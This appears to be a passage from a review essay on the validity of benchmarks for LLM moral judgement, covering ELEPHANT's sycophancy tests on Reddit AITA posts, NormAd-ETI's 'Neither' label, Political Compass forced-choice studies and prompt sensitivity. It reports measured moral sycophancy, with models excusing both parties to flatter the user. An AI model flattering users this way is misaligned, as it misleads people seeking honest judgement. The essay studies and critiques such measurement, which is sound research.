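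A model that disagrees with the top comment may be flattering the user, or it may just have different standards from the forum. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) therefore tested both sides of a conflict in *ELEPHANT*, the later version of the work. They took 1,591 posts that the forum had judged NTA and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other party's point of view. The model being tested then judged both versions, answering only YTA or NTA. They counted it as morally sycophantic if it answered NTA to both.

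The 11 models did this in 48% of pairs on average. The rate was 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o and 68% for Llama 3 8B. The test uses the forum's verdict only to select the conflicts, not to score the models. A model could side against Reddit every time and still get a perfect score, as long as it blamed the same party in both versions of each conflict. The test therefore avoids the main weakness of the label, but it has others.

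One problem is that the test forces a choice of verdict but omits NAH ("no assholes here"), the forum's verdict for cases where neither party is to blame. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, argue that clearing both sides requires inconsistent moral judgements. But a model may consistently judge that neither party did anything bad enough to deserve blame.

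The score also depends on how lenient a model is in general. A model that ignored who the user is and answered NTA at random 70% of the time would clear both sides in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of pairs, about the average rate in the study. A model that always answered YTA would also be ignoring who the user is, but it would score a perfect 0%.

Cheng and colleagues also tried to reduce sycophancy by rewriting the posts in the third person, so that the user no longer appeared as a party to the conflict. The rate at which the models cleared both sides barely changed, going from 40% to 35% for GPT-4o and from 67% to 68% for Llama 3.3 70B. If sycophancy towards the user were the main cause, the rate should have fallen more. The models may be lenient towards everyone, or they may favour whoever's point of view the story takes. Or they may still have treated the user as the main character, since two other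 models sometimes replied to third-person prompts with "you".

Wang (2026), in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, found that 52% of the retold stories had lost important details. Using only the faithful retellings lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, though it remained substantial. If a retelling leaves out what the other party did wrong, clearing both narrators may be the right response to the two stories as written.

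ELEPHANT also uses an LLM judge to check whether free-form answers validate the user's feelings, avoid clear guidance or accept the user's framing of the problem. On YTA posts, the models did these things 46 percentage points more often than the human commenters. That comparison is biased, because the human answers were top-voted comments on threads that had condemned the poster, and such comments are unlikely to be gentle. But the difference was about as large (47 points) on general advice questions, where the human answers hadn't been selected this way. So the models are fairly clearly more affirming than people who give advice online. They are too affirming only if the posters deserved criticism, and on the YTA posts the only evidence for that is the forum's verdict.

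The results may not carry over to the apps that most people use. Klem and Peters ran parts of the benchmark on four newer models, both through the developers' APIs and on the public chat websites. Sycophancy was generally more common on the websites, but DeepSeek's model cleared both sides 82.3% of the time through the API and 43% on the website. Such a score depends on the product and its settings as well as the underlying model.

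### Majority opinion as a defence

Researchers who use the forum's verdicts often say they aren't measuring moral truth. Li, Kang and De Bie (2025), in *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios*, treat the verdicts as a benchmark for "majority human opinion rather than objective moral truth". They tested five models on 847 highly rated posts, using the official verdict and leaving out contested cases. The models' majority verdict differed from the forum's on 36.0% of YTA posts but only 9.9% of NTA posts. Li and colleagues conclude that the models are more lenient than people.

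The defence works for a modest claim. If the official verdict represents the forum's opinion, the score measures how often a model's verdicts match that opinion and in which direction they differ. The asymmetry is too large to be due to chance, and it exists whether or not Reddit is right. A company could reasonably treat it as a warning that its chatbot excuses behaviour many people would criticise.

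Calling the verdicts "majority human opinion" overstates what they represent. The official verdict comes from the most popular comment, and the people who write and upvote comments aren't a representative sample of humanity. "Lenient" also only means lenient compared with the forum. The data can't show whether the models are too lenient or the models are fair and the forum is harsh.

The defence also doesn't match the question the models answered. Li and colleagues told each model to be "an impartial evaluator" and to determine whether the person had acted like an asshole. That is a normative question, not a factual question about what most Redditors think. A model might be able to predict that the forum would condemn someone and still judge otherwise, and it would get the same score as a model that couldn't predict the forum's verdict.

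Li and colleagues' translation experiment suggests that the models were indeed not reporting the forum's opinion. DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3 blamed the poster much less often when given the same posts in Chinese, with drops of over 20% on YTA posts. If they had been reporting Redditors' opinion, their verdicts should have stayed the same, because that opinion doesn't depend on the language a post is translated into. However, the translation may have altered the stories, since DeepSeek R1 did it and no human checked it.

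A benchmark of majority opinion could ask the factual question of what share of this forum's commenters would blame the poster. For the thread that split 60 to 40, a model that answered "about 40%" would get full marks, and its answer would account for the minority too. The model could still tell the poster that the 40% are right.

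## Acceptable, unacceptable or neither: what the NormAd-ETI score measures

NormAd-ETI, a benchmark of everyday etiquette, has a single option, "Neither", for everything that isn't clearly acceptable or unacceptable, whereas Reddit's commenters have separate verdicts for conflicts in which nobody is to blame and for posts that leave out too much. "Neither" is the reference answer for almost a third of NormAd-ETI's items, so a model's score depends heavily on how the model interprets that word.

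### Stories, rules and countries

In *NormAd*, Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024) set out to test whether language models can adapt their judgements of behaviour to different cultures. Their standard comes from the Cultural Atlas, a guide that explains other countries' customs to Australians. They used GPT-4 to turn the guide's etiquette entries into short stories, each paired with a specific rule and a more abstract value, such as appreciation for the host's effort. The corrected dataset has 2,615 stories covering 75 countries.

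| Reference answer | Stories | Example | Rule paired with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 943 | Alice offers Mark a plate of food with her right hand (India) | Pass objects with the right hand or both hands |
| No | 875 | Michael eats everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party (Egypt) | Leave a little food on the plate |
| Neutral | 797 | Alex shares lunch with a friend who turns up unexpectedly (Mexico) | It is fine to compliment the food whether or not you like it |

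A model judges each story under three conditions: with the rule, with the country and the value, and with the country alone. With the rule, the task is close to procedural, because the model only has to compare the story with the rule. With the country alone, the model has to know the local custom, which is a matter of fact. None of the conditions requires the model to decide whether Michael ought to leave food on his plate.

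For the Neutral items, Rao and colleagues took norms from outside the cultural region of the item's country. They told GPT-4 to write a story in which someone disregards "a completely different Rule-of-Thumb", so that the right answer to the closing question would be "Irrelevant". A Neutral label therefore means the rule doesn't apply to the story.

The prompt given to the models lists "Neither" as an option without this explanation, and the word has at least two natural readings. Suppose the rule is that guests take off their shoes when they enter a home. If a guest thanks her host for dinner, the rule doesn't apply. If she walks down the hall in her shoes and takes them off at the living room door, the rule applies, but it's unclear whether she has followed it. "Neither" would be a sensible answer in both cases, although the label is meant to cover only the first.

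The people who validated the dataset had more help than the models. Their instructions included a story that was irrelevant to its rule, with the explanation that "we can't say anything about social acceptability". In a separate test that imitated the models' task, two graduate students saw the rules and matched 98% of the Neutral labels. The best models of the time matched 42%, which Rao and colleagues attributed to overconfidence and a tendency to agree. The students' result suggests that a careful reader can usually work out what "Neither" means when the rule is visible. It doesn't show how much of the models' lower score came from poor judgement and how much from the lack of a definition for "Neither".

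### Two decisions in one answer

Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, audited the benchmark's construct validity, or whether its score measures what its name suggests. They point out that each answer combines two decisions:

- **Applicability:** does the norm bear on what the character did?
- **Conformity:** if it does, did the character follow it?

The tests covered five small open-weight models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and two much stronger commercial ones, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which the paper calls frontier models. Each model answered the original question and two separate ones. The applicability question had two options, that the norm bears on the action or that it doesn't, with an instruction not to judge whether the action is acceptable. The conformity question was a forced choice between Yes and No, scored only on the 1,818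 stories labelled Yes or No.

To score the separate questions, they used Youden's J, a measure that originally comes from medical testing:

$$J = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1$$

For applicability, sensitivity is the share of Neutral stories for which the model correctly answers that the norm doesn't apply. Specificity is the share of the other stories for which it correctly answers that the norm does apply. If a model answers "doesn't apply" for 80 of 100 Neutral stories and 30 of 200 others, its sensitivity is 0.80 and its specificity is 0.85, so J is 0.80 + 0.85 − 1 = 0.65, compared with 1 for a perfect model. A model that always answers "applies" would be correct on two thirds of these stories, but its sensitivity would be 0 and its specificity 1, so its J would be 0, the same as for random guessing.

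These are the averages for the seven models. Neutral recall is the share of Neutral stories for which a model answers "Neither" to the original question.

| | With the rule | With country and value | With country alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original question | 78.4% | 61.2% | 54.6% |
| Neutral recall, original question | 0.470 | 0.141 | 0.048 |
| J for applicability | 0.629 | 0.237 | 0.045 |
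| J for conformity | 0.876 | 0.679 | 0.534 |

Applicability falls almost to chance when only the country is visible, while conformity stays well above it. The single accuracy figure hides this difference.

A model that never answers "Neither" can't score above 1,818/2,615, or 69.5%, on NormAd-ETI, however well it knows each country's etiquette. When given only the country, Gemini 3.8 Flash identified none of the Neutral stories but gave the reference answer for about 94% of the rest. Most of its errors were therefore on Neutral stories, even though its overall accuracy of 65.3% makes it look as if it gets a third of everyday situations wrong.

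This affects how to read later work that reports only accuracy. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (Ki, Rudinger and colleagues, 2025), pairs of small models debated each story with the rule in view, and a larger model settled any remaining disagreement. Llama 3 and Gemma 2 scored 64% and 69% alone and 80% after debating. They may have become better at applying etiquette rules or readier to answer "Neither", and overall accuracy is compatible with both explanations.

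Singh and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy mainly to the Neutral stories. Weighted by the number of stories, these account for just over half (about 54%) of the fall between the first condition and the last, and stories labelled "No" account for another 37%. On average, the models recognised 92% of violations when given the rule and 66% when given only the country. So a good part of the decline seems to come from gaps in the models' knowledge of local customs.

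The models also make opposite errors on the conformity question. Given only the country, Gemma 4 E4B accepted 51% of the violations, while Ministral 3B rejected 90% of the acceptable acts. Of the dataset's 22 stories in which someone breaks a Latin American rule about gifts, Gemma accepted all 22, GPT-5.6 accepted 19 and Gemini accepted one.

### Judging Maria without the rule

One of the audit's examples shows the problem with Neutral stories when the rule is removed. Maria arrives early, greets her host warmly and thanks her before leaving. The story is paired with a rule to dress neatly and avoid old or dirty clothes, and with the value of personal presentation. It is labelled Neutral because neither relates to what Maria does.

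GPT-5.6 answered "Neither", the correct answer, when it was given the rule. It answered "Yes" when given the country and value, and "No" when given only the country. Mistral 7B answered "Yes" all three times.

In the last condition, the model is told only that the country is Peru and has to judge whether Maria's behaviour is acceptable there. Yes is a reasonable answer, since she was friendly and thanked her host. No might be reasonable too if early guests are a nuisance in Peru, but both answers count as wrong. To match the reference answer, the model would have to guess that a rule it wasn't shown was about clothes. The item was also written for Austria, not Peru. In the corrected dataset, the country shown with a Neutral story is always incidental.

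The separate applicability question doesn't solve this problem. When the prompt gives only the country, the model has to say whether "that country's norms" apply to what Maria did. Peru surely has norms about greeting and thanking a host, so the sensible answer is yes, which the answer key counts as wrong. The label was correct for a question about the clothing rule, but the benchmark reuses it for a question about Peru. Other datasets similarly reuse descriptions of an item as findings that it breaks a rule.

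An average J of 0.045 is therefore weak evidence that models are bad at recognising which norms apply, because a person who knew Peruvian etiquette perfectly might score about the same. Singh and colleagues make a similar point when they write that the benchmark "asks a less answerable question" in this condition. But they also describe applicability as the weaker of two capabilities, and the results with the country alone can't establish that.

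The middle condition is fairer because a reader can see that personal presentation has little to do with thanking a host. Rao and colleagues gave students from India, China and South Korea 12 items each about their own country, with the value and the country but no rule. The majority answers matched about 92% of the labels, both overall and for Neutral items. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that the value is often enough for people. On the applicability question, Gemini's J in this condition was 0.51 and GPT-5.6's was 0.38, so even the stronger models may have a real weakness here.

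### Rewording the question

If the trouble is an undefined option, the obvious repair is to define it. Singh and colleagues tried four other versions of the prompt:

- **Neither defined:** one added sentence tells the model to choose "Neither" if the rule doesn't apply to the action.
- **All three defined:** the prompt also explains that Yes means the action follows the rule and No means it violates the rule.
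- **Control:** the added sentence tells the model to choose "Neither" if the situation is "neither clearly A nor clearly B".
- **Four options:** the norm is relevant and the action violates it; it is relevant and the action follows it; it is irrelevant and the action seems acceptable anyway; or it is irrelevant and the action seems unacceptable.

The control was meant to have no content, so that any improvement would come from allowing the model to answer "Neither". The table shows averages over the seven models. Each cell gives the results with the rule, with the country and value, and with the country alone.

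| Prompt | Neutral recall | Accuracy on Yes and No stories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.47 / 0.14 / 0.05 | 0.92 / 0.82 / 0.76 |
| Neither defined | 0.80 / 0.50 / 0.17 | 0.79 / 0.68 / 0.70 |
| All three defined | 0.73 / 0.44 / 0.08 | 0.93 / 0.79 / 0.75 |
| Control | 0.66 / 0.35 / 0.19 | 0.89 / 0.71 / 0.68 |
| Four options | 0.94 / 0.77 / 0.69 | 0.55 / 0.50 / 0.36 |

Defining "Neither" raised recall a great deal when the rule was visible, but more than half of that gain also appeared with the control. Singh and colleagues conclude that part of the improvement comes just from permission to answer "Neither". But the control may also act as a definition, because its wording, "Neither clearly A nor clearly B", describes an ambiguous case, which is the other natural reading of "Neither". When only the country was given, the control did slightly better than the definition, which fits the explanation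 that a definition about rules can't help when no rule is shown.

The four-option prompt has the best recall but is the worst overall. When the country was the only context given, the models called the norm irrelevant for 69% of the Neutral stories, but also for 59% of the Yes and No stories. The difference between those rates, J, is only 0.10, so the models had mostly become more likely to answer "irrelevant" whether or not the story was Neutral.

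Singh and colleagues find that no single prompt can replace the two separate questions. That holds for the country condition, where nothing works. With the rule visible, however, their own results for the prompt that defines all three options are better than that conclusion suggests. The prompt raised Neutral recall from 0.47 to 0.73 without reducing accuracy on the other stories, so total accuracy rose from 78% to about 87%. Its J for detecting Neutral stories was 0.68, slightly above the 0.63 for the dedicated applicability question. A researcher who only wants a fairer score on the rule condition could get most of the benefit by adding three sentences to the prompt.

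Separate questions are still useful because they show which decision went wrong. *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), which predates the audit, trained a model to judge first whether a value is relevant to a situation, and then whether it supports the action, opposes it or could do either. For a lie that protects a friend's feelings, economic well-being is irrelevant, honesty opposes the lie and the friend's well-being supports it. This scheme separates "doesn't apply" from "it depends", which "Neither" combines.

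### When models confuse the two decisions

Asking about applicability separately helps only if the model answers that question. A character who passes a plate with the left hand breaks the rule about the right hand, and one who uses the right hand follows it. The rule bears equally on both stories. A model that understands the question should therefore answer "doesn't apply" equally often for Yes stories and No stories. Singh and colleagues call the difference between the two rates the conflation gap:

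$$\text{gap} = \text{rate of ``doesn't apply'' on No stories} - \text{rate on Yes stories}$$

With the rule visible, the gaps in percentage points were:

| Model | Conflation gap |
|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | +60.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | +56.0 |
| Mistral 7B | +55.1 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | +11.4 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | +6.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.7 |

The published rates imply that Gemma classified the rule as not applicable in about 66% of the stories where someone broke it and about 10% of those where someone followed it. It seems to have treated "bears on the action" as something like "fits the action". The two frontier models did not make this distinction and classified the rule as applicable in 97 or 98% of the Yes and No stories.

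When the small models see only the country, the gap shrinks to an average of about 2 points, but this doesn't indicate better understanding. Ministral answered "doesn't apply" for 99% of the Yes and No stories in that condition, so its gap had to be small.

Frontier models keep the decisions separate. Singh and colleagues suggest that small models may not represent the two ideas separately, but describe this as suggestive rather than demonstrated. The evidence that size is the cause is thin. The two Qwen models have far smaller gaps than the other three, and the 4-billion-parameter one does much better than Mistral 7B and Gemma, which are both larger. Differences in training could explain that pattern at least as well. The audit also reports that the gap changes sharply with the wording of the question, which is easier to explain if some models misread "bears on" than if they lack the concept.

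Models don't need to reason before answering to avoid conflation, either. GPT-5.6 ran with its hidden reasoning switched off and was as free of conflation as Gemini, which always reasons internally.

At least one small model, Gemma, did better when it had to write a short explanation before its answer. Its gap with the rule visible fell from 56.0 to 15.2 points, and its J for applicability rose from 0.55 to about 0.73. Explaining how a rule relates to a story may make a model less likely to confuse a broken rule with an irrelevant one. But the two Gemma runs used different software, and Singh and colleagues ran each condition only once, so the rationale may not account for all of the improvement.

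GPT-5.6's gap was already close to zero and stayed there, at +2.2 points. On the original question with the rule visible, writing a rationale lowered its Neutral recall by 9 percentage points. A rationale therefore doesn't always resolve the ambiguity of "Neither".

### How far the audit's findings reach

Seven models are enough to show that the original score can mislead, because the 69.5% ceiling follows from arithmetic and the rule's absence can be seen in the prompt. Explaining the conflation would take more models. The comparison between small and frontier models includes only two frontier models, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effects of size, training and reasoning. Averages over all seven also combine two very different groups, so the mean J of 0.629 is well below GPT-5.6's 0.81 and well above Ministral's 0.28.

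Singh and colleagues used the benchmark's labels without having people relabel the stories. In the original validation, which used an earlier version of the dataset, most crowd workers accepted the label for 87% of the sampled items. The frontier models' near-unanimous answers on the Yes and No stories suggest that those labels are right about whether the rule applies. The Neutral labels are less certain, because the same models, when shown the rule, agreed that it was irrelevant for only about five in six Neutral stories. The rest could be the models' mistakes or stories to which the rule arguably does apply.

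There is also no human result for the condition that gives only the country, where the audit's criticism is strongest. If people from that country also answered Yes or No to most Neutral stories, that would confirm that the label is at fault. This could be tested inexpensively by asking a few dozen Peruvians to read about Maria and say whether she behaved acceptably.

The audit covers one benchmark, and other datasets with a "neutral" option may define it properly. For a successor to NormAd-ETI, Singh and colleagues recommend a separate label for applicability, a definition of every answer, and a conformity score that covers only cases where the builders have declared that a rule applies. Maria's story would then test whether a model can recognise that a dress code is irrelevant, but only if the model is shown the dress code.

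## Forced choice against open answers: the Political Compass Test and later studies

NormAd-ETI at least lets a model answer "Neither", but many tests of values and opinions have no such option. One of the most widely used is the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 statements, such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents choose from "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree". A weighted sum of their answers places them on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian, each running from −10 to 10.

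*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 12 studies that gave the Political Compass Test to language models. Ten of them used prompts meant to make the model choose one of the four answers, which some researchers saw as a way to bring out its real biases. Röttger and colleagues objected that if a model doesn't take sides by default, the side it takes when told to choose is poor evidence of its views. They were the first to test systematically how much such prompts affect the answers.

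### Four experiments on the same 62 statements

| Change to the prompt | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Show the options but don't insist on a choice | 10 | Models picked one option for 0 to 76% of statements |
| Insist, in four increasingly forceful ways | 10 | From almost no valid answers (GPT-4) to 100% (one Mistral model) |
| Paraphrase the opening question in ten ways | 2 | Contradictory answers to 14 statements (Mistral) and 23 (GPT-3.5) |
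| Ask for free text instead of an option | 2 | Mostly "agree" became mostly "disagree" on 23 statements (Mistral) and 19 (GPT-3.5) |

In the first experiment, three of the four GPT models never picked an option, and the fourth picked one once. Two of the researchers read 100 invalid answers from across all ten models. In 95, the model stressed that it couldn't have opinions, but 63 gave arguments for both sides and 22 for one side. Only six were refusals. Most of these answers discussed the statement in ways that the four options can't record.

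The forcing prompts ranged from "Only answer with the label" to a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped giving valid answers when the prompt mentioned such consequences. The forcing prompt therefore partly determines which models a study can place on the compass.

Röttger and colleagues tested the paraphrases on the two models that gave the most valid answers, an early version of Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5. Replacing the opening question with a near synonym moved Mistral from −3.6 to −6.0 on economics and from −5.2 to −3.5 on social questions. GPT-3.5 moved about as far, and both moves exceed the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's 2020 chart. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant throughout. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reconstructed the test's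 unpublished scoring and found that changing an answer from one extreme to the other shifts the result by 1.11 points for an average economic statement and 0.47 for a social one. At that rate, two or three such changes would produce Mistral's economic move.

In the last experiment, the models wrote blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts about each statement, and GPT-4 classified the texts as agreeing, disagreeing or neither. Its labels matched human ones almost perfectly. Across the two models, 42 majority positions changed from "agree" to "disagree" and none changed the other way. Random instability would have produced changes in both directions, so the models either agree too readily when they see a list of options or object too readily in opinion pieces.

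Separate evidence supports the first explanation. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models 29 psychological questionnaires that include both statements and their opposites. Models that agreed more with the statements also agreed more with the opposites, whereas people who agree more with the statements agree less with the opposites.

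Röttger and colleagues also report that the open answers were more right-wing on economics and more libertarian on social questions. This may only be because the models disagreed with more statements, since the political direction of each change depends on which statements they had agreed with before. The open prompts removed the list of options but still told the models to take a clear stance.

### Newer models

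The Political Compass Test is still in use. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that fixed choices lose much of what an open answer would contain, but defends them because the study needed millions of responses. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) uses both formats for political questions, multiple choice to produce scores that can be compared and open text to be closer to how people use chatbots.

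The models Röttger and colleagues tested are now old, and none of the later studies discussed here repeats all four of their experiments. The most encouraging result comes from Madur's *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026). Madur gave five frontier models ten moral scenarios in two wordings each, and every model reached the same verdict on both wordings for at least nine of the ten. Madur concludes that such models are substantially more robust to paraphrase than earlier research would predict.

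That comparison is less favourable to the newer models than it looks, because Röttger and colleagues used ten wordings of each statement and counted a contradiction if any two answers conflicted. Suppose a model departs from its usual answer on 5% of wordings, independently. Two wordings will then agree about 90% of the time, which fits Madur's results. But the chance of at least one departure in ten wordings is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%, which is close to GPT-3.5's rate of 23 contradictions in 62 statements (37%). The newer models may well be more stable, but these numbers don't show that they are.

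Newer models seem more decisive when they have to choose. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule. Earlier research on the same source material found that models often split their answers about evenly. In the new study, 19 of the 22 leaned towards keeping the rule, and for most developers the newer releases leaned further. But the models could choose only between the two actions. When *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" to direct questions about their values, they did so between 48% and 100% of the time.

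Translation can also reverse a forced choice. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) tested Claude models on 18 trade-offs between two values in English and Korean. Claude Fable 5 favoured one value in English and the other in Korean on five of the trade-offs, and the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models did so on two to four.

### The dispute over forced choice

Researchers disagree about how seriously forced choice distorts results, and Didenko and colleagues review the evidence. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models' answers to survey questions looked close to random after correcting for preferences for certain option positions and labels. Kabir and colleagues found that the effects of cultural alignment were stronger without a closed list of options. These findings differ, but both imply that the format matters. CDEval, a benchmark of cultural values with two options per question,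 examined six free-text answers from GPT-4 and found that five favoured neither option. STONIC, another benchmark, compared models' answers to a values questionnaire with their free-text responses to situations. The median rank correlation was 0.04, so the questionnaire answers barely predicted the free-text responses, although this result rests on only 14 cases.

By contrast, Moore and colleagues found that models were relatively consistent between multiple-choice and open questions. Shen and colleagues found unstable answers to the World Values Survey under every scoring method they tried, and free text wasn't the most robust. Two more recent studies support the view that forced choice distorts results only to a limited extent. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) added "Prefer not to answer" to questions that test for social bias, and this rarely changed models' preferences by more than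 5 percentage points. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) added a compromise and a reframed option to two-option dilemmas. The share of choices that favoured any given value changed by at most 8.4 points for GPT-5 and two Claude models.

The two sides are partly measuring different things. Suppose a model that is free to abstain does so on 80 of 100 dilemmas, picks the first action in 14 and the second in 6. When it has to choose, it picks the first in 70 and the second in 30. Both times, it picks the first action in 70% of the dilemmas where it makes a choice, so a researcher who compares those percentages will find that forced choice changes nothing. A researcher who counts the choices will find 80 more when the model can't abstain. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* compares the percentages and *Mind the Gap* counts the choices, so both can be right.

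Consistency claims also often concern rankings or directions. Didenko and colleagues' own benchmark uses forced choice between two defensible actions in 224 situations. They tested 20 models and found that changing the role, topic, language or temperature moved scores by more than 20% of the scale, while the order of the models stayed fairly stable. This result is useful for judging which of two models is more traditional, but it doesn't bear directly on the dispute because every condition used forced choice.

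The stable order could also come from models preferring an option for its position. The options always appeared in the same order, and the second option counted towards the score in 129 of the 141 situations where a word-based check could tell which one did. A model that consistently preferred second options would therefore get a consistently higher score. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) summarises research which found that models favour particular option labels whatever the options say, and that the label a model rates as most probable often differs from the answer it writes out.

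Swapping the order of the options and averaging the results, as Sauter and Schirmer did, removes position bias from the average but can also hide it. A model that always picks the first option averages 50%, and so does a model that is equally likely to pick either option in every dilemma, whatever their order.

### When every model chose "balanced"

Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, tested how altruistic models are. In a pilot, each scenario had a selfish option, an altruistic option and a balanced one, and every model chose the balanced one every time. Andric then removed that option and gave 24 models 17 scenarios three times each, telling them to answer only A or B. On average, the models picked the altruistic option 65.6% of the time, with a range from 48% to 85%.

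Andric holds that forced choice reveals "true preferences hidden by hedging". This view has some merit, because a test on which every model gives the same answer can't tell them apart, and models may pick a middle option just because it is there. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found that adding "Unknown" to questions with fixed answers raised abstention by 34.5%, so models are more likely to avoid committing when given that option, even if the question has a known answer.

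But "balanced" isn't always a hedge. In one scenario, a friend has $100 and can keep it all or donate it all. Most people would consider giving some away a good answer, and perhaps the best one. In another, the choice is between waiting for help and swimming out to a drowning stranger, and advice to wait may be based on the rescuer's safety or on what works. In a third, the options for dividing $10 are to keep everything or to split it evenly, so the altruistic option is also the balanced one. The figure of 65.6% therefore depends a good deal on where Andric placed the two options.

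Both versions measured a real disposition. The pilot measured what models recommend when a compromise is available, and the main study measured which way they lean when it isn't. The pilot seems better for predicting the advice users will get, because people with $100 can usually give away $20. The forced version is more relevant to decisions with only two outcomes, such as whether to report a colleague. A study could better test whether "balanced" is just a preference for the middle option, whatever that option involves, by varying its content. If a model chose the middle option as often when it meant donating $10 as when it meant donating $90, that would suggest the model was responding to the label.

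The study's main conclusion has a similar problem. The models rated their own altruism at 5.65 on a scale from 1 to 7. Andric converts this to 77.5%, compares it with the 65.6%, and concludes that models overestimate their altruism. But a rating and a share of binary choices are different units, so an accurate self-description need not produce equal numbers. Harder scenarios would have widened the gap without any change in the models' self-knowledge.

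### Changing the story or the instructions

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) removed both the answer options and the obligation to choose, whereas Röttger and colleagues never removed both. They gave 2,939 dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5 72B, and measured how often the verdict changed when they altered either the story or the instructions.

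| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (three identical runs didn't all agree) | 8.3% |
| Trivial edit to the story | 7.5% |
| Added line meant to sway the judgement | 10.8% |
| Story retold from another point of view or without the forum's language | 24.3% |
| Explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| No instructions and no list of verdicts | 55.0% |

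(A system prompt holds a developer's standing instructions, separate from the user's message.)

Removing the instructions mostly shifted verdicts away from blaming the narrator. The share of answers that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 21% gave no verdict. The models mostly offered support and practical advice instead. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that models act as a "moral judge" in structured tests because the prompt elicits it, not because they normally behave that way.

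Some of the changes counted in the 55% are probably disagreements about how to read the advice. Another language model sorted the free-form advice into five verdicts, and when two people did the same for 100 answers, they agreed on only 66% (kappa 0.57). Agreement was higher (89%) on whether an answer blamed the narrator at all, so the fall in blame is the more reliable finding.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also conclude that changes to the instructions matter more than anything else they tested. But the comparison isn't like for like, because they tested the instructions on a smaller sample with equal numbers of each of four verdicts. In the full set, more than half of the verdicts blame the other party, and these are by far the most stable. Verdicts that blame everyone or no one change much more often, and they make up a much larger share of the smaller sample.

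The figure for point of view needs a similar qualification, because most of the effect may come from no longer asking who is "the asshole". One of the two retellings kept the first person and removed only the forum's language and labels, yet it changed 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person version.

Added lines could backfire. One man asked whether he was wrong to question his anxious girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, and three of the four models blamed nobody. When he ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead of the question, three models blamed him. A reader might reasonably find him less sympathetic too, so a changed verdict is not always a mistake.

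Sauter and Schirmer deliberately made the benefits of breaking a rule explicit, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced a stranger with a relative. These changes made most models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. In a survey of 132 people, human answers shifted by similar amounts, from 8 points for explicit benefits to 12 for relatives. A model that didn't respond to any of these changes would be more consistent but less like a person, and arguably a worse judge.

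### Thinking before answering

A model that reasons at length might depend less on how a question is asked. Madur compared the instant and thinking modes of the same five models on 100 scenarios, including trolley problems, harmless taboos and current policy disputes. Each model gave a binary verdict and named the ethical theory that best described its answer.

| Model | Verdict changed | Named theory changed |
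|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 15% |

Thinking changed the stated justification more often than the verdict, partly because the models could choose from six theories but only two verdicts. The differences between models are hard to interpret because the models did very different amounts of thinking. Claude used an average of 33 reasoning tokens (word fragments) per answer, while Qwen used 2,639.

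The models agreed well overall, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 in instant mode and 0.79 with thinking. On the 21 scenarios where at least one model had dissented in instant mode, alpha was only 0.08, and thinking raised it to 0.23. Madur presents this increase as tentative because it would not be statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Some return towards agreement was also likely in any second test, because Madur picked these scenarios for their disagreement in instant mode. Conversely, on the other 79 scenarios, where agreement in instant mode was perfect by definition, thinking produced four new dissents.

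Reasoning didn't remove the effects of the instructions either. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested four reasoning models on their smaller sample and found that 19.4% of verdicts changed overall. Sauter and Schirmer switched reasoning on as a check and found only marginal differences.

### Emotional wording on contested and agreed cases

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, added an emotion to short descriptions of what someone did. For example, they put "Feeling joy" or "Feeling remorse" before a sentence about buying a puppy from a breeder instead of adopting one. Seven models rated how acceptable each act was on a scale from 1 to 7.

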